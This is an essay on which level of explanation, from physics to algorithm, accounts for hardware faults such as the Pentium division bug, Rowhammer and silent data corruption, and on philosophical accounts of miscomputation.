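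### What the goal already contains

Even a blind search needs a goal, but not every design goal is algorithmic. Thompson scored circuits only on their average voltages during two tones, and radio engineers specify frequencies and power. For a computer, the goal is arguably algorithmic from the start, because we ask for a circuit that adds rather than one with certain voltages.

Designing a new computer nearly always requires the algorithm, because in practice a designer has to give a rule for what the machine should output. In principle, a designer could instead list the voltages a 64-bit adder should produce for each pair of inputs. But the list would have 3.4 × 10³⁸ entries, and nobody could write it without knowing how to add or having a working adder to copy.

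In Marr's terms, though, "add these numbers" states the problem without specifying a procedure. The designer has to know what the machine should compute, but not necessarily how it will compute it.

People can therefore design a machine without an algorithmic explanation of it. To ask for one as complex as a processor, though, they need a general description of what it should compute. If they also understand how its parts do this, they can find a design with far fewer trials, adapt it to a new specification and prove that it works in cases nobody will ever test. With unlimited computing power, a perfect predictor could check every arrangement of parts on every input, so the savings in trials would not matter, but someone would still have to specify which outputs were right.

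## Which level explains a fault?

When a computer gives a wrong answer, an engineer wants an explanation that shows what to change. Sometimes that is an entry in a table, and sometimes it is a voltage or the distance between two wires. Faults are a good way to compare algorithmic and physical explanations because engineers can check whether a repair works.

In October 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that his Pentium, then Intel's newest processor, gave the wrong value for 1/824633702441. Other Pentiums made the same mistake, but his older computers got it right. The best-known failing division is 4,195,835 / 3,145,727. The correct answer is 1.3338204, but a faulty Pentium returned 1.3337391. Multiplying the faulty answer by the divisor gives a number 256 too small. After weeks of bad publicity, Intel agreed to replace all the faulty chips, which cost it $475 million, as Shirriff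 recounts in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024).

### Five wrong entries in a table

In long division, each step produces one digit of the answer. We multiply the divisor by that digit, subtract the result from what is left, and move on. Choosing the digit is the slow part, because it has to be exactly right. The Pentium used a faster method called SRT division, after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the late 1950s. It allows negative digits, so a digit can be slightly too large if the next one makes up for it. For example, the answer 29 can come out as 3 tens minus 1.

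The Pentium worked in base 4 with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If p is the remainder, d the divisor and q the chosen digit, each step calculates

next p = 4(p − qd).

*The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) explains why the remainder must stay between −8d/3 and 8d/3, where d is the divisor. Even if every later digit is 2, together they can only account for 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + …, or 8/3, times d, so they can't make up for a remainder larger than that.

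To choose q, the chip rounded p and d down to a few binary digits and looked them up in a table with 2,048 entries. Five entries that should have been 2 were 0. Edelman describes the method in enough detail to follow the famous division by hand. The chip scaled the two numbers to about 1.0004 and 1.5, so p had to stay between about −4 and 4. The scaling also halved the quotient.

| Step | Remainder p | Digit q |
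|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0004 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.9985 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.9942 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.9766 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.9065 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.6259 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.5036 | −1 |
| 8 | 3.9857 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.9427 | should be 2, but the table has 0 |

If the ninth digit is 2, the next remainder is 4 × (3.9427 − 3), or 3.77, and the division continues normally. If it is 0, the next remainder is 4 × 3.9427, or 15.77. The chip can only hold remainders between −8 and 8, so 15.77 wraps around to −0.23. The remaining steps correctly divide this wrong remainder, and doubling the quotient gives 1.3337391.

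Very few divisions reach a bad entry. Edelman shows that the chip can reach one only from the entry just below it, and only if the fifth to tenth binary places of the divisor are all 1. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, puts the rate at one in 9 billion random divisions at double precision.

### A repair that removed transistors

Shirriff examined the table's circuitry under a microscope and found that 16 entries were missing, 11 of which had no effect. He thinks Intel's engineers used the wrong boundary line when they worked out which entries should be 2. Intel blamed a script that failed to copy some entries to the chip. Janeba, in *The Pentium Problem*, mentions a third explanation, that someone had wrongly proved that the chip would never use those entries. All three explanations are about the table, and none involves a broken transistor. The transistors did what physics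 and the layout required.

To save space, Intel's engineers had replaced the table with a grid of transistors in which each row can produce many entries at once, so the five entries had no particular place on the faulty chip. Shirriff found that the repaired chip's grid had hundreds fewer transistors, although newspapers had reported that Intel fixed the chip by adding some. Intel had set all the unused entries to 2, which made the pattern more regular, so the grid needed 74 rows instead of 112. Those 74 rows were completely different from the old ones, and Shirriff says nobody can point to the transistors that fixed the bug. The repair is easy to describe in terms of the table, where the entries above the boundary are now 2 instead of 0.

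A perfect predictor would have returned 1.3337391 for the old chip and 1.3338204 for the new one. An engineer who already knew the right answers could have used it to test changes to the grid until this division came out right, but that would not have shown that the other failing divisions had the same cause. Pratt counts 1,738 failing pairs of numbers at single precision alone, and correcting the five entries fixes them all. Saying that the chip divides would not have helped either, because that claim turned out to be false. The useful explanation was at the level of the procedure, between the circuit and the task.

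Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits, worked out the procedure without opening the chip. He started from 23 numbers whose reciprocals came out wrong. Their pattern suggested division in base 4, and the rarity of the errors suggested an adder that saves its carries for later. According to *Undocumented Corner*, a magazine column from the time, he then built a model that predicted other failures and confirmed them on a real Pentium. Jonas and Kording had data on every transistor but learned less about their chip's procedures, partly because they chose not to rely on what engineers know about processors. Coe also had unusually informative errors to work from. Edelman notes that for some remainders two digits are equally good, and where the table has no bad entry, a correct answer is not enough to tell which one the chip used.

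### When the voltage is the explanation

Some of the first Intel 386 processors, which preceded the Pentium, occasionally multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly, but only at certain combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed. A faulty Pentium, by contrast, gave the same wrong answer every time. Shirriff traces the 386 fault to a layout that left too little electrical margin for the worst case, so someone who studied only the multiplication procedure would have found nothing to correct.

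Memory chips have a similar but far more common problem. A cell in ordinary computer memory stores a bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, behind a transistor switch. A wire called the wordline turns on all the switches in a row. The charge then flows onto vertical wires called bitlines, where amplifiers read and restore it. Because charge leaks, the computer has to refresh every row regularly, at least every 64 milliseconds in the memory that Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) tested in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*.

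Programmers assume that reading memory changes nothing and that writing changes only the chosen address. Kim and colleagues showed that both assumptions can fail. When a computer opens and closes the same row of memory cells many times, some cells in nearby rows leak charge faster and lose their bits before the next refresh. This happened in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. It took as few as 139,000 accesses, or about 7 milliseconds at roughly 50 nanoseconds per access.

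This effect, known as Rowhammer, can't happen according to the program-level description. A number in memory may change although no instruction wrote to it. To explain the change, we have to know which rows of memory cells are next to each other on the chip, and the addresses that programs use don't show this.

### How one row disturbs another

In 2014 Kim and colleagues could only suggest possible mechanisms. Even the two main mechanisms that researchers had identified since then did not fully explain the measured errors, according to *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026). A more recent account by Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Device-Level Physical Framework for DRAM Read Disturbance*, combines three processes:

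- While a wordline is on, defects in the silicon near it can capture electrons. When it switches off, they release the electrons, and some end up in a neighboring cell. The exact position of a defect can change the amount of lost charge by orders of magnitude.
- Each time a wordline switches, it slightly changes the voltage on the next wordline. The switches in that row are supposed to be closed to current, but for a moment they leak more.
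- The amplifiers drive the bitlines to full voltage, which increases leakage from other cells on the same bitlines. For a cell at high voltage, Bai and colleagues measured about nine times as much leakage through its switch.

The electron traps and the coupling between wordlines affect only nearby rows. The bitlines reach much further, which probably explains how opening a single row can disturb cells in as many as 3,072 rows, as Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025) report in *ColumnDisturb*. In one module, bits flipped within the standard refresh period. The first error appeared up to five times sooner in newer chips than in older ones.

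The trend for Rowhammer itself is less clear. *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) reports that the number of activations needed to flip a bit fell from 140,000 in 2014 to 4,800 in 2020. The 2020 figure is for activating the rows on both sides of the victim row, so the two aren't directly comparable. Since then, tests on DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, have found values between 5,000 and 12,000.

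The cause is physical, but a detailed physical simulation is not much use for predicting which bits will flip in a working computer. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model*, point out that detailed device models of commercial chips aren't available, and that such a simulation couldn't run alongside a computer's memory traffic. Their model has just three types of cell, which differ in how they respond when a neighboring row opens or closes. They fitted it to 72 measurements per module and tested it on 178 new ones. It predicted the number of activations before the first error to within 15% in 94.4% of cases.

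This model is at an intermediate level. It leaves out individual electrons but includes details that programmers ignore, such as how long a neighboring row stays open. In Rosas and colleagues' terms, the stored bits alone are not a closed level, because their future also depends on charge and on recent activity nearby. Adding a record of that activity brings the level closer to being closed.

The repairs work at this intermediate level too. After 2014, most computer makers refreshed memory more often, according to *Retrospective* (Mutlu, 2023). *ARTA* (2026) describes an April 2024 update to the DDR5 standard that gave each row a counter. When a row's count gets too high, the chip signals the computer to allow time for refreshing the rows at risk. Taneja and Qureshi estimate that this method reduces performance by about 8.4%, even when nothing unusual is happening. Yüksel and colleagues estimate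 that refreshing often enough to prevent ColumnDisturb in future chips would cut a system's throughput by 42.1% and raise its energy use by 67.5%. They propose a method with less overhead that refreshes only the rows at risk.

### Processors that are silently wrong

Processors can also make mistakes without crashing or reporting an error. Google engineers measured how common this is in the company's data centers. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 in every million chips have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 in every million can silently produce wrong results. The rate varied between 318 and 1,857 per million across eleven hardware platforms, and the newest was not clearly better than the oldest.

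In tests on processors known to be faulty, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. The same program may give a right answer one day and a wrong one the next, because the result depends on the chip's internal state, voltage, clock speed and temperature. Programmers often spend a long time looking for a bug in their code when the cause is the hardware.

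An explanation of such a fault has to refer to one particular chip. Other chips of the same design run the same program correctly, so the algorithm and circuit diagram don't need to change. The usual repair is to replace the chip.

### Bad designs and broken machines

Philosophers call computing the wrong thing "miscomputation". Piccinini's *The Importance of Miscomputation* distinguishes malfunctions of the machine from mistakes by its designer, programmer or user. Fresco and Primiero's *Miscomputation* (2013) classifies errors by the level of description where they occur, and argues that malfunctions are only one type of error.

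| Fault | Was the chip built as designed? | Was the design right? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium division | yes | no, the table was wrong |
| 386 multiplication | yes | no, the layout left too little margin |
| Rowhammer | mostly | no, neighboring cells affect each other |
| Defective Google processor | no | yes |

The Pentium had a design error, and the Google processors malfunction. The 386 and Rowhammer faults are harder to classify. Both are design errors to a circuit designer, because the chips behave as anyone who fully understood the layout would expect, but they look like malfunctions to a programmer, because the hardware doesn't work as its manual describes. Each level provides a design that the level below implements, so the same fault can be a design error at one level and a failure to implement the design at the level above. This is a good reason to classify faults by level, as Fresco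 and Primiero do.

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) argues that software as a type, rather than as a copy in a particular machine, can have unwanted effects but can't fail to do what it is supposed to do. The Pentium's table partly supports this. A procedure with five zeros in its table isn't broken, since it is well defined and gives the same results every time. But it is the wrong procedure for dividing, which is what Intel's customers complained about.

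Tucker thinks Piccinini defines miscomputation too broadly, as do Fresco and Primiero. A laptop with a dead battery fails to do what it should, but it isn't miscomputing because it isn't computing. In *Miscomputing Individualistically*, Tucker argues that a machine miscomputes only if it computes something in a way that violates a norm, so we need to know what it is computing while it malfunctions. The Pentium is computing SRT division with a faulty table. After a Rowhammer error, the processor may be running the right algorithm on the wrong data. It is harder to say what a defective processor is computing if it is wrong once in 51 days, and there may be no simple procedure that includes its mistakes.

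### Is "wrong" a physical property?

A faulty chip obeys the laws of physics, so a perfect predictor's output would not distinguish the Pentium's wrong answer from a right one. Defining an error physically, as behavior that differs from that of most similar chips, works for the defective processors at Google. It fails for the early Pentiums, which all gave the same answers, and for the memory modules from 2012 and 2013, which were all vulnerable. Defining an error as a departure from the circuit diagram also fails for the Pentium, because the chip matched its diagram.

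A reader of Piccinini's post asked how miscomputation differs from a problem about rule-following that the philosopher Saul Kripke raised in 1982. Suppose someone has always added correctly but has never added numbers above a certain size. Kripke asked what makes it true that they followed the rule for addition and not another rule that gives different answers for larger numbers. Piccinini replied that Kripke was writing about people, while miscomputation concerns brains and artificial computers. But Kripke also discussed machines, and argued that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on what its designer intended, not on its physical properties alone. For example, a faulty Pentium flawlessly computes a function that equals division except for some rare pairs of numbers, but it is faulty because Intel sold it as a device for dividing.

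Tucker argues in *How to Explain Miscomputation* that what a system computes depends on the system itself, while what it ought to compute can depend on its surroundings. For example, anyone with the Pentium chip could find the zeros in its table, but they would need to know what the chip was for to call those zeros mistakes.

A reductionist can reply that the manuals, the engineers' brains and the customers' complaints are physical too. As with signed and unsigned addition, supervenience still holds if the physical state includes more than the chip. But to find the error there, the reductionist would have to work out that people wanted the chip to divide, and what the right quotient was. Whether the chip's answer is wrong therefore depends on people's purposes, which are part of the physical world, as well as on the chip's own physics.

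### Keeping the description true

An algorithmic description of a chip holds only under physical conditions that engineers have to maintain. Even a proof that an adder is correct assumes that its gates follow their truth tables. A memory address continues to hold the value 7 only because the hardware refreshes its cells and limits how much neighboring cells disturb them.

*On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) lists the usual protections against silent errors. Guardbands are margins that keep a chip away from conditions in which it would fail. Error-correcting codes store extra bits so that the hardware can detect and often repair a flipped bit. Engineers can also run a calculation twice and compare the results. None of these eliminates silent errors, and running everything twice takes a lot of extra computation.

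Sometimes the algorithm provides a way to check results without repeating the whole calculation. Suppose a processor multiplies the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the column (5, 6). The results should be 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39. Adding the two rows first gives (4, 6), and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56, which is also 17 + 39. If a fault changes 17 to 16, the results add up to 55 instead of 56. For large tables of numbers, this check takes much less work than repeating the calculation.

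The check works the same way whether the cause is a weak transistor, a flipped memory cell or a burst of radiation, so it can't show which of these it was. Google's engineers returned a small fraction of their defective chips to the manufacturers for detailed study. In 36% of those cases, the manufacturer could not reproduce the fault.
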